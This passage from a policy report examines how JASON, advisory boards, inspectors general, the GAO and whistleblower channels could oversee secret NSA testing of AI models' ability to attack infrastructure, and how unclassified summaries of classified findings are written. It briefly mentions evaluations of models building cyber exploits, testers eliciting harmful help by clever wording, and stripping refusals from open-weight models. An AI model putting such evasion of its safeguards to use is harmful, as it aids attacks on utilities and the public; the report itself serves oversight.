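Even so, the study had political consequences. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal* credits it with greatly reducing the pressure to resume large-scale production. Congress refused to fund the Reliable Replacement Warhead for fiscal year 2008, and President Obama ended the program in 2009. After a second JASON study in 2009 found that existing warheads could last decades more, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that JASON appeared to have prevented a wasteful program. That may give JASON too much credit, since many members of Congress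 also objected to the cost and wanted a nuclear strategy first. In Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, an NNSA spokesperson later pointed out that JASON's estimates covered most types of weapon but not all, as JASON's own summary had made clear.

### The 2019 letter and the 2026 study

In 2018 a Senate committee asked for a new assessment of plutonium aging. The request was too broad for one summer, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would start with a short letter. The NNSA sent the letter to Congress in April 2020, more than four months after JASON finished it (NNSA 2020).

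The letter reported no "impending issues" with the warheads, but it criticized the laboratories for giving aging research too little priority and warned that their simulations might not be valid for older pits. It also urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible". The detailed findings are in a secret appendix. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA used this brief letter in part to justify its production plans. When an official cites a JASON finding, it is therefore worth checking whether the group studied the question for two years or for one summer.

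Congress later ordered a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the two-page unclassified summary, reports that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far don't call present weapons performance into question. JASON still recommended building the capacity to make pits in case problems develop later.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the production plans, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. The NNSA sent a copy with all the text blacked out, the group reported on July 15 in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The agency cited an exemption that protects internal deliberations. A day later, the public's chance to comment on the draft environmental study for expanded pit production ended, according to *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026)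 by SRS Watch, a group that is suing over the plans.

The NNSA released the summary on August 7 but kept the full report secret. The summary contains no figures for any weapon and no obvious secrets, although its cover restricted it to the NNSA and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists suspected that the agency was suppressing an unwelcome result. That is unproven, but the agency's reversal within three weeks makes it hard to believe the summary needed protection.

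### JASON's work on AI and hacking

JASON has studied both AI and threats to infrastructure, but mostly before today's AI models existed. In a 2010 report for the Pentagon, *Science of Cyber-Security*, JASON observed that computer security has no fixed laws like those of physics, because attackers adapt. It recommended better experiments and clearer reporting of results.

In a January 2017 report for the Pentagon on AI, JASON described rapid progress in deep learning but considered human-level general AI a distant prospect. It also warned that engineers couldn't easily verify deep learning systems or explain their failures. The warning has proved much more accurate than the forecast. Five months after the report, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

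JASON has also worked on a problem closer to infrastructure. In 2019 the NNSA was planning a study with the group on the cybersecurity of operating equipment, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*. JASON's recent contract has covered cyber risks to space systems. This work gives the group some background for AI testing, but it doesn't replace experience with the models.

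### How independent JASON is

JASON chooses its own members, and in 2002 it refused to let DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and then its sponsor, select new ones. Physics World reports that the relationship broke down and JASON came under a more senior Pentagon research office.

JASON has much less control over its funding. In March 2019, days before its contract expired, the Pentagon canceled the competition for a new one. In a letter, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, contracting officer Hilton (2019) wrote that the research office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare, so a contract for many studies didn't make economic sense. This rationale covered only the research office's needs, although other agencies relied on the same contract and the NNSA was planning three studies of its own. The office refused to discuss the decision, and nobody has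 shown that it was retaliating for a particular report.

The NNSA kept JASON going in June with an eight-month, $5 million contract (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). In December, Congress directed the Pentagon to work with the group again (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The Pentagon later requested no money for JASON, so the House added $3 million for its overhead. In 2021, MITRE won a new contract worth up to about $47 million.

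JASON still existed in December 2026, but its future was uncertain. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* shows that agencies could order studies only until August 27, 2026, after one extension. A separate order, HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026), pays MITRE up to $7 million to manage the group until the end of February 2027. In May the Pentagon began looking for organizations to run JASON under a new contract, which it planned to limit to federally funded research and development centers and similar university centers. It's unclear whether the Pentagon has signed one. Without a new contract or another extension, JASON could finish its current studies but couldn't take on an AI study through the usual route.

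The records also differ on which Pentagon office is the sponsor. The 2021 award notice names the office for acquisition and sustainment, while later records name the office for research and engineering. The difference matters little for a review of the NSA's work, because both offices and the NSA answer to the Secretary of Defense.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to make outside advice to the government more open and less one-sided. A committee under the Act needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and make its records available, except for classified and other protected material.

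The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally doesn't cover JASON, because a contractor manages the group and JASON picks its own members. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover a panel set up by a contractor to advise the Food and Drug Administration. Being outside the Act makes JASON quicker to use for a secret AI review, but also easier to use without outsiders knowing.

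A committee under the Act can still discuss secrets in a closed meeting if an official finds in writing that a legal ground for closing it applies. The agency must normally publish a notice at least 15 days ahead. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), a typical example, announced that a three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, would be closed because the classified and unclassified parts were too intertwined to separate. It still gave the date, the chair's name and the subject, a missile test range in the Pacific, and it invited written statements from the public. A similar notice for the classified benchmark would tell outsiders that a review was taking place and give a utility engineer an address for questions about the tests.

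Some agencies can avoid these duties. The Act exempts the CIA and the Federal Reserve, and it exempts committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence when the director finds that national security prevents them from complying. Clayton, who leads both that office and the government's new AI task force, could therefore lawfully set up a secret panel of AI experts. The NSA has no general exemption, but in 2002 Congress created an Emerging Technologies Panel to advise the NSA director on subjects including encryption and exempted that panel from the Act. Its members could be well placed to question the benchmark, but they are appointed by the NSA director and report to him or her.

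A current lawsuit may clarify when the Act applies. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth created Project Meridian, a panel on future warfare whose members include Elon Musk and the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on November 2. Their *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the panel had already met at least twice without following the Act's rules. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO said the Pentagon was presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service". If the court accepts that description, agencies will find it easier to take advice in private from people with a financial interest in it. That would matter for AI testing too, because Musk's businesses include xAI, whose models the government tests.

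### The Defense Science Board and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, was the Pentagon's main scientific committee under the Act for 70 years. In 2017 one of its task forces publicly warned that for at least the next decade, the most capable foreign hackers would probably outmatch American defenses of critical infrastructure. The board could work with classified information and still publish a clear conclusion about infrastructure, as a review of AI testing would need to do.

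In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the board merged with the Defense Innovation Board, which had worked on bringing commercial technology into the military, to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026) promised "speed and clarity" from the new board. It had members by March and held the Huntsville meeting in May, but it has given no public sign of examining the NSA's AI tests.

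Defense secretaries of both parties have exercised broad control over such boards. In 2021 Lloyd Austin dismissed the members of dozens of them at once while he reviewed whether the Pentagon needed the boards. A board member who criticizes a secret AI finding has even less protection than an FFRDC, which at least has a contract.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was closer to what AI testing needs. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to investigate major hacking incidents and exempted it from the Act. Its members came from government and private companies. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, was about Chinese hackers who had broken into Microsoft's email service and read American officials' messages. The board got information from 20 organizations and experts and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in.

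The investigation also led Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 the company had published what it believed was the likely cause. By November it had admitted to the board that this account was inaccurate, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board could not compel testimony. It succeeded because its members knew the technology well enough to keep asking the right questions, and because the company expected a public report.

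In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. The department doesn't appear to have named replacements, so the board probably couldn't investigate an AI-assisted attack on a water plant today. Even if revived, it would be better at explaining past attacks than at checking predictions.

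### What these panels could add to AI testing

JASON would be most useful for questions that don't change with each new model. It could examine whether the benchmark measures a threat to infrastructure, how the NSA handles uncertainty, and what evidence would justify moving the threshold.

The encryption findings of 2026 suit JASON even better. Estimating how much computing power an attack would need is largely a matter of mathematics and physics, and a delay of a few months would do less harm than in a model test. But JASON would need the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted, so the companies would have to cooperate.

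JASON is too slow to review individual models. The pit review lasted two years, and even the 2019 letter didn't reach Congress until the following spring. The government may have a new model for only 30 days, and a finding about it can go out of date within weeks, as the British "Cooling Tower" result did. A panel could review the NSA's decisions on a batch of earlier models but could do little about the one being tested now.

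Most professors also don't regularly work on getting AI agents to attack control systems, though some members surely use current models in their own research. A tester's choice of tools can greatly change the result, as it did in the substation tests. A JASON team should therefore have an independent evaluator or an Energy Department laboratory run the tests it requests, and should read the logs itself.

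JASON's reputation may matter as much as its technical work. People on both sides of the argument over plutonium pits cite it, and its findings have changed what Congress was willing to fund. A little-known contractor with the same evidence would find it harder to convince a committee that the NSA had made a mistake, or to persuade a skeptical AI company to accept the NSA's conclusions.

The NSA has little reason to commission criticism of its own benchmark, so Congress would probably have to order a JASON study, as it did for plutonium pits. The law should specify the questions, guarantee access to the logs, and require JASON to send an unclassified version directly to Congress by a fixed date. Nuclear Watch got its copy of the pit report from Senator Bingaman's office in 2006, but in 2026 the public had to ask the NNSA, and the first copy it received was blacked out.

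## Auditing the process through inspectors general and the GAO

JASON sees only what its sponsor decides to show it. By contrast, the NSA's inspector general has a legal right to the agency's records, including classified ones, and can start a review without an invitation. An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general. When Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, a Senate committee argued that people who run a program should not control its auditors.

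### Which office could examine which part

Seven inspectors general have some claim on the testing of AI models.

| Inspector general for | What the office could examine |
|---|---|
| NSA | The benchmark, the test logs, decisions about the threshold, and the agency's spending on tests |
| Defense Department | Instructions from the Defense Secretary's office to the NSA, and contracts with FFRDCs |
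| Intelligence community | Programs under the Director of National Intelligence, including his office's part in AI policy |
| Energy Department | Tests at the national laboratories |
| Homeland Security | CISA's advice to the NSA and its warnings to infrastructure operators |
| Treasury | The department's part in designing the voluntary framework, and its handling of tips from companies |
| Commerce | CAISI's tests, the reported pause in its publications, and the June export directive |

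The White House has no inspector general. If the Commerce Department's auditors looked into the pause at CAISI, they could collect the messages that CAISI received, but they could not demand the National Cyber Director's internal emails about the decision.

With so many offices involved, each might see only part of the process. Congress has dealt with this problem before. It requires seven inspectors general to report jointly every two years on how agencies share information about cyber threats, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Six of the seven are in the table above. Congress could add the NSA's inspector general and ask the group to report on AI testing too.

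Without such a law, the offices must resolve overlaps themselves. If they can't agree on who will investigate, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the affected department decide. The intelligence community's inspector general, Christopher Fox, has asked Congress for the power to set binding procedures and name a lead office.

### Access to records and people

Inspectors general can usually see all of their agency's records and interview its staff, who risk discipline if they refuse to cooperate. They can also subpoena documents from outsiders, including an AI company's copy of its test results. They would probably use that power sparingly with AI companies, since a company that receives a subpoena may stop volunteering its models. Most inspectors general can't compel outsiders to testify, though the Defense Department's can after notifying the Attorney General.

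Auditors may not get the records they have a legal right to see. Fox's office has a right to "direct access" to intelligence agencies' information at any level of classification, but it lacks the computer connections to retrieve most of it. The office reported substantive delays between October 2025 and March 2026, and explained that it often has to request records through units that are close to the people it is investigating or led by them. It issued no subpoenas in that period. Auditors of an AI test should therefore copy the logs directly from the test computers, so that the testers can't choose which runs to hand over.

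An agency may also refuse auditors access. *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists databases, including immigration and border systems, to which the Homeland Security Department revoked or denied its inspector general's access. If the department treated CISA's records the same way, its auditors could not check what CISA had told the NSA.

Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year. They can report a particularly serious problem in a "seven-day letter" to the agency head, who must send it on to Congress within seven days. These letters are rare, but discovering that the NSA had cleared a dangerous model by mistake would be a good reason to write one.

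### When officials can stop an audit

An agency head normally may not prevent an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit. Congress made exceptions for several departments that handle secrets:

- **NSA:** The Defense Secretary, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence, can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests. He must send Congress his reasons within seven days.
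- **Defense Department:** The secretary can stop an audit that requires access to intelligence or other sensitive matters. The inspector general tells Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to explain.
- **Intelligence community:** The Director of National Intelligence can stop a review to protect vital national security interests, and must give the intelligence committees his reasons within seven days.
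- **Treasury and Homeland Security:** Each secretary can stop an audit on certain sensitive subjects, including intelligence. The inspector general then sends Congress the secretary's written reasons, along with a response in the case of Homeland Security.

The Energy and Commerce Departments appear to have no equivalent of the Defense Secretary's power to stop an audit. The NSA director can't stop one either, so an inspector general who meets resistance at the agency should ask whether the Defense Secretary has issued a formal order. Congress must hear about any such order, and without one the NSA has to cooperate.

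Officials seem to have used these powers very rarely. They have little reason to, because they can delay an audit for months by responding slowly to document requests, which does not trigger a report to Congress.

### What an audit can establish

Auditors compare what an agency did with what it was supposed to do. For an AI test, they would need the NSA's written test procedure, the rule for crossing the threshold, the unpublished framework, and the general laws on records and spending. In August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government appeared to have run the process informally for eight weeks, without published criteria or timelines. If the NSA has no internal written criteria either, the auditors should report that as their first finding.

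Once they had criteria, auditors could answer several questions from earlier chapters. Dated versions of a file would show whether officials wrote the threshold rule before or after they saw a model's score. Emails would show whether the director consulted the officials named in the order, and whether an analyst's objection reached the director or was dropped from the final draft. Auditors could also examine how the government chose the organizations that get models early. De Mooy says there are roughly 100 of them and notes that nobody has published the selection criteria.

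The invented water utility example shows the limit of such work. The testers reported 6 successes in 40 runs, or 15%, which was above the 10% threshold. Suppose an auditor finds that the test computers recorded 64 runs, and that the 24 unreported runs all failed. Including them lowers the rate to 6 in 64, or 9.4%, which is below the threshold. The auditor can discover this without knowing anything about pumps. But if the testers reply that they left out those 24 runs because the replica had crashed, only someone who understands the replica can judge whether they were right to do so.

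If the official procedure specifies an unrealistic replica, a clean audit shows only that the testers used it as instructed. A reader would therefore learn little about the model from a press release stating that the inspector general "found no problems" with an AI assessment.

Inspectors general can hire people to fill this gap. Fox's office already uses an outside accounting firm to audit the finances of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and a contractor to review its information security. An inspector general could hire control engineers from an Energy Department laboratory, or an independent AI evaluator, to reread a sample of the NSA's logs. The experts would still need clearances, but the inspector general would choose them and write their questions, which removes the main weakness of a review the NSA commissions. The inspector general's right to the files would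 also make it harder for the NSA to argue that the experts had no need to know.

How long a review takes depends partly on its type. According to Fox's office, audits require more evidence and often take longer than inspections and evaluations, which are more flexible. An inspection of three or four completed model tests would be a sensible start, because its findings could improve the procedure while the NSA was still using it.

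### The cost of the NSA's tests

Auditors naturally examine spending, but the public figures on AI are easy to misread. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) cited current and former officials in reporting that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced computer chips. The money was meant to let spy agencies make full use of the latest AI models.

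The request covered several agencies, its stated purpose was using AI, and the report appeared ten days before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, so the amount requested is not the cost of testing models under the order. Some of the chips might also run tests later, and an auditor would have to work out how much of their cost to count.

The testing program runs on existing appropriations, so an auditor should first ask which ones. Agencies may spend money only for the purposes Congress approved. For example, if the NSA paid for tests from a fund for protecting military networks, its lawyers should have a written explanation of why the tests qualified. The auditor should also ask whether AI companies supplied free computing time, since federal law restricts agencies from supplementing their budgets with outside help.

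Invoices and usage records could also help with the technical question, because a model's score depends partly on how much computing it can use. The records would show how much computing the NSA bought for each run. If the agency had limited every run to save money, a reviewer would know that a low score might understate the model's ability.

Financial records may be too poor to show reliably even what a test cost. The intelligence community's inspector general reported that the accounting firm examining ODNI's fiscal year 2025 financial statements gave no opinion on them because it couldn't get enough evidence. The NSA keeps separate accounts, which may be better.

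### Reviews of classification since 2010

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general at agencies with the power to classify new information to evaluate their agencies' classification practices twice, by the end of September 2013 and again three years later.

For the first round, Homeland Security's inspector general examined a sample of about 370 classified documents and found errors in declassification instructions, source citations, and markings in roughly 60 of them, or 16%. The office recommended, among other things, that the department finish testing and introduce a new software tool for marking documents and count its classified holdings more completely. The Justice Department's inspector general also looked at a limited sample in 2013. It found no widespread misclassification but did find officials who persistently misunderstood the rules, and it made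 14 recommendations.

These results look much milder than the officials' estimates of overclassification, which ran to half or more. They don't refute those estimates, because they mostly measure whether documents are marked correctly, and a correctly marked document may not need to be secret. A reviewer can easily see that a document lacks a declassification date, but deciding whether its release would damage national security means second-guessing an expert on the subject, which auditors are understandably reluctant to do.

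A later law required the intelligence community's inspector general to check every two years whether ODNI had accurately classified a representative sample of its finished intelligence reports. The *Semiannual Report* describes the third such review, but the review's results are in the classified version. The requirement ran only through fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, so Congress would have to extend it to get further reviews.

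The same method would suit the NSA's AI files. An inspector general could draw a random sample of paragraphs from completed assessments and ask the responsible official to identify the damage that releasing each one would cause. Outside experts could judge whether the answers made sense. The inspector general could publish the share of answers that failed without revealing any paragraphs.

### If an employee thinks a finding was distorted

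Suppose an NSA analyst believes that managers dropped the 24 failed runs to push a model over the threshold. The analyst can report this to the inspector general of the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence community. All three can lawfully receive classified information, but the analyst could go to prison for giving the test results to a journalist.

An analyst who wants the complaint to reach Congress can submit it as an "urgent concern". Fox's office describes the procedure:

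1. The inspector general decides whether the complaint meets the legal definition of an urgent concern.
2. If it does, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. A credible complaint goes to the Director of National Intelligence.
4. The director must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days.

The definition covers serious or flagrant problems in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity that involves classified information, and lying to Congress about such an activity. It excludes differences of opinion on public policy. Deliberately hiding failed runs might well qualify, but an unrealistic replica probably would not, even though it could do more harm. An inspector general might also decide that testing a commercial AI model isn't an intelligence activity. An analyst who knows that the NSA gave a committee the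 wrong score should say so prominently, because a false statement to Congress fits the definition more easily.

Many people who work on AI tests can't use the procedure because it is open only to employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies. Fox's office turned away someone who alleged that a defense contractor was misusing Top Secret information, because the complainant's employer didn't count as part of an intelligence agency. A tester at CAISI would also be ineligible and would have to go to the Commerce Department's inspector general.

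Between October 2025 and March 2026, the office received seven complaints under this procedure and sent none to Congress. Three did not meet the definition, two came from ineligible people, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. In one rejected case, the complainant had no documents and no firsthand knowledge of what the officials intended, and more evidence arrived after the 14-day period ended. The inspector general may have been right each time, and seven cases are too few to judge the system. Still, they suggest that an analyst should identify the exact records that would prove a claim before filing it, and leave those records in place.

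The inspector general's first decision, whether a complaint describes an urgent concern, matters most because the procedure ends if the answer is no. If the inspector general accepts that the concern is urgent but doubts the complaint's credibility, the complainant can still take it to the intelligence committees, following security instructions from the Director of National Intelligence. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the government's AI task force, so he could be the one giving instructions on how to send Congress a complaint about his own program.

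A complaint can also take far longer to reach Congress than the official timetable allows. Press reports in February 2026 described an NSA-related complaint that reached congressional leaders about eight months after it was filed. Greenblatt (2026), a former chair of the inspectors general's council, vouched for the integrity of Tamara Johnson, the former acting inspector general, in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, but wrote that he did not know the specific facts.

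The law forbids reprisals, but its protection is slow. Fox's office finished six reprisal investigations in those six months and upheld part of one complaint. Four of the six have case numbers from 2023, so they had apparently been open for about two years or more. An employee who loses at their own agency can ask for an outside panel to review the case, and 28 such requests were under evaluation at the end of March.

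An earlier NSA dispute shows the benefits and drawbacks of going to an inspector general. In 2002 three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive program for analyzing digital communications. They argued that the NSA had rejected a cheaper and better system, ThinThread, which its own staff had built. After about two years, the auditors produced a secret report that supported much of the complaint. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, and a heavily redacted version of the report became public in 2011.

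An audit can examine a technical dispute in some depth, at least when there are two systems to compare. But in 2007 FBI agents investigating a newspaper leak searched the homes of all four complainants, who were never charged. They also searched the home of Thomas Drake, an NSA employee who had helped the auditors and whose prosecution later collapsed. An analyst who knows this history might reasonably decide not to report concerns about an AI test.

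### Dismissals and empty posts

All these powers depend on inspectors general who are willing to antagonize their agencies. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general. Shane (2025) reported in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* that they included Robert Storch at the Defense Department. Storch had earlier been the NSA's inspector general, so his dismissal removed someone who already knew that agency.

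The president may dismiss an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving either. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, calling the violation "obvious" (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2025). She did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given the required notice and dismissed them again a month later.

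In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Inspectors general were never protected from dismissal without cause, so the ruling doesn't directly settle whether a president must give notice before firing them. But it makes it less likely that Congress could protect them with a stronger law.

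Several inspector general posts that matter for AI testing were vacant even before 2025. The dates below come mainly from *Length of Time IG Position Vacant*, a government list from about August 2025, and from GAO vacancy records.

| Inspector general for | Latest public information |
|---|---|
| NSA | Vacant from December 2022; Kevin Gerrity was acting in September 2025 |
| Defense Department | Trump dismissed Storch in January 2025 and later nominated Platte Moring |
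| Intelligence community | Christopher Fox, in office in spring 2026 |
| Energy Department | Vacant after the January 2025 dismissals, and still vacant that August |
| Homeland Security | Joseph Cuffari, in office in March 2026 |
| Treasury | Vacant from mid-2019 until at least August 2025 |
| Commerce | Vacant from January 2024; nobody was using the acting title in September 2026 |

The NSA entry rests partly on the GAO's *Inspector General of the National Security Agency (NSA)*, and anyone planning to file a complaint should check who holds the post now. The Commerce entry comes from the GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*. The law generally allows an acting official to serve for 210 days, or 300 around a change of president. The GAO found that Duane Townsend was still using the title of acting inspector general in December 2025, after his time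 had run out. A Federal Register listing from that month shows a deputy inspector general, Roderick Anderson, at the head of the office. The Commerce inspector general's office is the best placed to investigate the pause in CAISI's reports and the suspension of Anthropic's models.

The GAO found in 2018 that offices under acting inspectors general could still carry out their duties, according to Good Morning America. But that was before the mass dismissals. An acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job also has a reason to avoid upsetting the White House, which could discourage an audit of the NSA's most secret AI program.

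Inspectors general are losing money and staff too. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that Trump's 2027 budget would cut the Commerce Department's inspector general by 21% from its 2024 level, and the Defense Department's by 6%. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026) describes a report by House Democrats that says the Treasury's office lost nearly a third of its staff. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) found canceled reports and deleted web pages across these offices.

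Oversight of inspectors general is also weak. Their council investigates complaints against them, but the White House budget office denied it funding for fiscal year 2026, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. In *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), the GAO reported flaws in how the government oversees them. A panel of his peers found in 2024 that Cuffari had abused his position, but he kept his post through the dismissals. An inspector general with a poor record can evidently still be useful to Congress, since in March 2026 Cuffari wrote to the committees that oversee his department while it was denying his office access to databases.

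### The Government Accountability Office

The GAO works for Congress. The Defense Secretary can't order it to stop work, and the president can't dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. The last full term ended in December 2025. In November 2026 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs held a hearing on Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland (*Nominations*, 2026). Ueland has worked in Trump's White House budget office, so senators had good reason to ask how he would handle an audit of the administration's programs.

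The GAO can do technical work because it has its own scientists and can ask the National Academies to help it find outside experts. Its review of the X-ray laser dispute established what Teller and Woodruff had told officials. It also established that Woodruff's letters correcting Teller went unsent because the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, did not want them sent. That record was valuable even though the review didn't settle whether the laser would work.

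Access is the main problem at the NSA. The GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive requires intelligence agencies to cooperate with the GAO as far as possible, but it generally excludes reviews of "core" intelligence work, including collection, analysis and funding. The NSA could argue that the cost of its AI tests is intelligence funding. The GAO could answer that judging a commercial product before its release is closer to civilian regulation, but nobody appears to have tested that argument.

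Congress has not always used the access it had. In 2008 David Walker, then Comptroller General, told a Senate subcommittee that the GAO still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because it wasn't getting any requests.

The GAO could start more easily with the civilian agencies. It could ask how CISA turns a secret finding into a warning, how long the warning takes to reach a small water utility, and whether the utility understands what to do. It could also examine CAISI's records from before June 2026 and ask why the center's reports became rarer. If CISA or an Energy Department laboratory holds a copy of an NSA assessment, the GAO could request it from that agency or laboratory, though the NSA would probably object. Most of this work would require little access to the benchmark, and the GAO could publish much of what it found.

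## Writing an unclassified summary of a classified annex

An audit or outside review of the NSA's benchmark would usually produce a classified report. Someone then has to decide how much of it a water utility, an AI company or a voter may read. The government often puts the classified material in an annex and releases the main text, or keeps the whole report classified and releases an unclassified summary. Nearly everyone will see only the public part, and few readers can check it against the classified material.

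In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a two-part report on Chinese AI models. The table of contents lists five findings, two public annexes and, on page 49, a classified annex. The foreword names three companies the committees questioned and discloses that members received classified briefings, so readers at least know some of the evidence is secret.

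One important claim is harder to trace. The committees write that a Chinese open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, but the foreword attributes this only to "an American frontier AI developer". They also cite a weaker finding from NIST, which readers can look up, that the model was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

### How a two-part report is made

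Authors mark each paragraph, table and caption of a classified document with its own classification level, such as U for unclassified or S for Secret. One secret fact makes the whole paragraph secret. If an analyst writes in one paragraph that a model reached a pump controller in 4 of 40 runs and names the unrepaired flaw it used, nobody can release that paragraph, even if the count alone would be harmless. Authors who expect to publish should put the two facts in separate paragraphs from the start.

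The next step is to separate conclusions from sources and methods. In an AI test, the conclusion is what the model managed to do. The methods include the attack tools, the tasks and the layout of the replica, and the sources might include a company's confidential files or an intercepted message about a planned attack. Sometimes the conclusion reveals the method, for instance by naming the product the model broke into. The author can then write "a widely used controller" instead, which is safer but less useful to a utility checking whether it owns the product.

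Officials can black out the classified words or rewrite the text. Blacking out words keeps the original wording and shows where the gaps are, but it can make a document unreadable, as it did when the NNSA redacted JASON's summary on plutonium. A rewritten summary is easier to read, but readers can't see where information is missing, and each change of wording can shift the meaning. The summary's author should therefore state what kinds of information were left out.

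Before the author can release the summary, an official with authority over the classified information has to confirm that none of it remains, and other contributors check whatever came from them. For an AI test, those could include CISA, an Energy Department laboratory and the company that built the model. Reviewers also have to consider what outsiders could work out by combining the summary with public facts. Finally, someone must delete any blacked-out text from the file, because agencies have more than once published documents from which readers could copy it.

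This review can take months, but it doesn't have to if the writers planned for publication. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it on July 17. It presumably had few secrets to remove, so nine days is probably close to the minimum for an NSA result.

### A test of faithfulness

A faithful summary leads readers to the same overall judgment as the full report, with less detail. A summary of a technical finding must keep five things from the original.

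| What to keep | What the summary should give | A common way to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | The level stated in the annex, and the reason for it | Deleting "we judge" or "probably" |
| Dissents | How many people or offices disagreed, who they were, and about what | "Some experts disagree" |
| Scope | The model version, the equipment, and the access the model had at the start | "Water systems" for one replica |
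| Number of trials | Successes and attempts, with the interval | "Repeatedly", or a percentage alone |
| Direction of uncertainty | Whether the known flaws make the result too high or too low | "The test had limitations" |

Authors often confuse confidence with probability. Under the intelligence agencies' writing standards, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 80%, while confidence describes how good the evidence is. Analysts can think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one small test. If the summary keeps "likely" but omits the low confidence, readers will assume the evidence is better than it is.

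The direction of uncertainty is the easiest of the five to leave out, because a general warning about limitations seems honest enough. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) states the direction clearly. CAISI tested whether people could get harmful help from the model by wording their requests cleverly, and explained that the results were a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so readers know that the real risk is higher than the test results suggest.

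### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In the fall of 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies wrote a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks. Such an estimate gives the agencies' joint judgment, and those that disagree can add dissents. On October 4, three days after finishing the estimate, the agencies released a 25-page public paper on the same subject. Congress authorized the war a week later.

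A central dispute was about aluminum tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, and in 2001 a shipment was seized in Jordan. The CIA and most other agencies believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to make fuel for a bomb. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to this. The tubes matched the size and alloy of ones Iraq had already used in small artillery rockets.

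The Energy Department still agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau went further in its dissent. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but did not think the evidence made a compelling case that he was pursuing a comprehensive program to get them. It also thought the tubes were probably not meant for a nuclear weapons program.

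The public paper mentioned the dispute over the tubes, saying that most intelligence specialists believed they were for centrifuges but that some thought they were probably for conventional weapons. It did not say who the doubters were. Readers couldn't know that they included the government's own centrifuge experts, and might have given the doubts much more weight if they had. The paper also left out the State Department's broader objection to the nuclear case.

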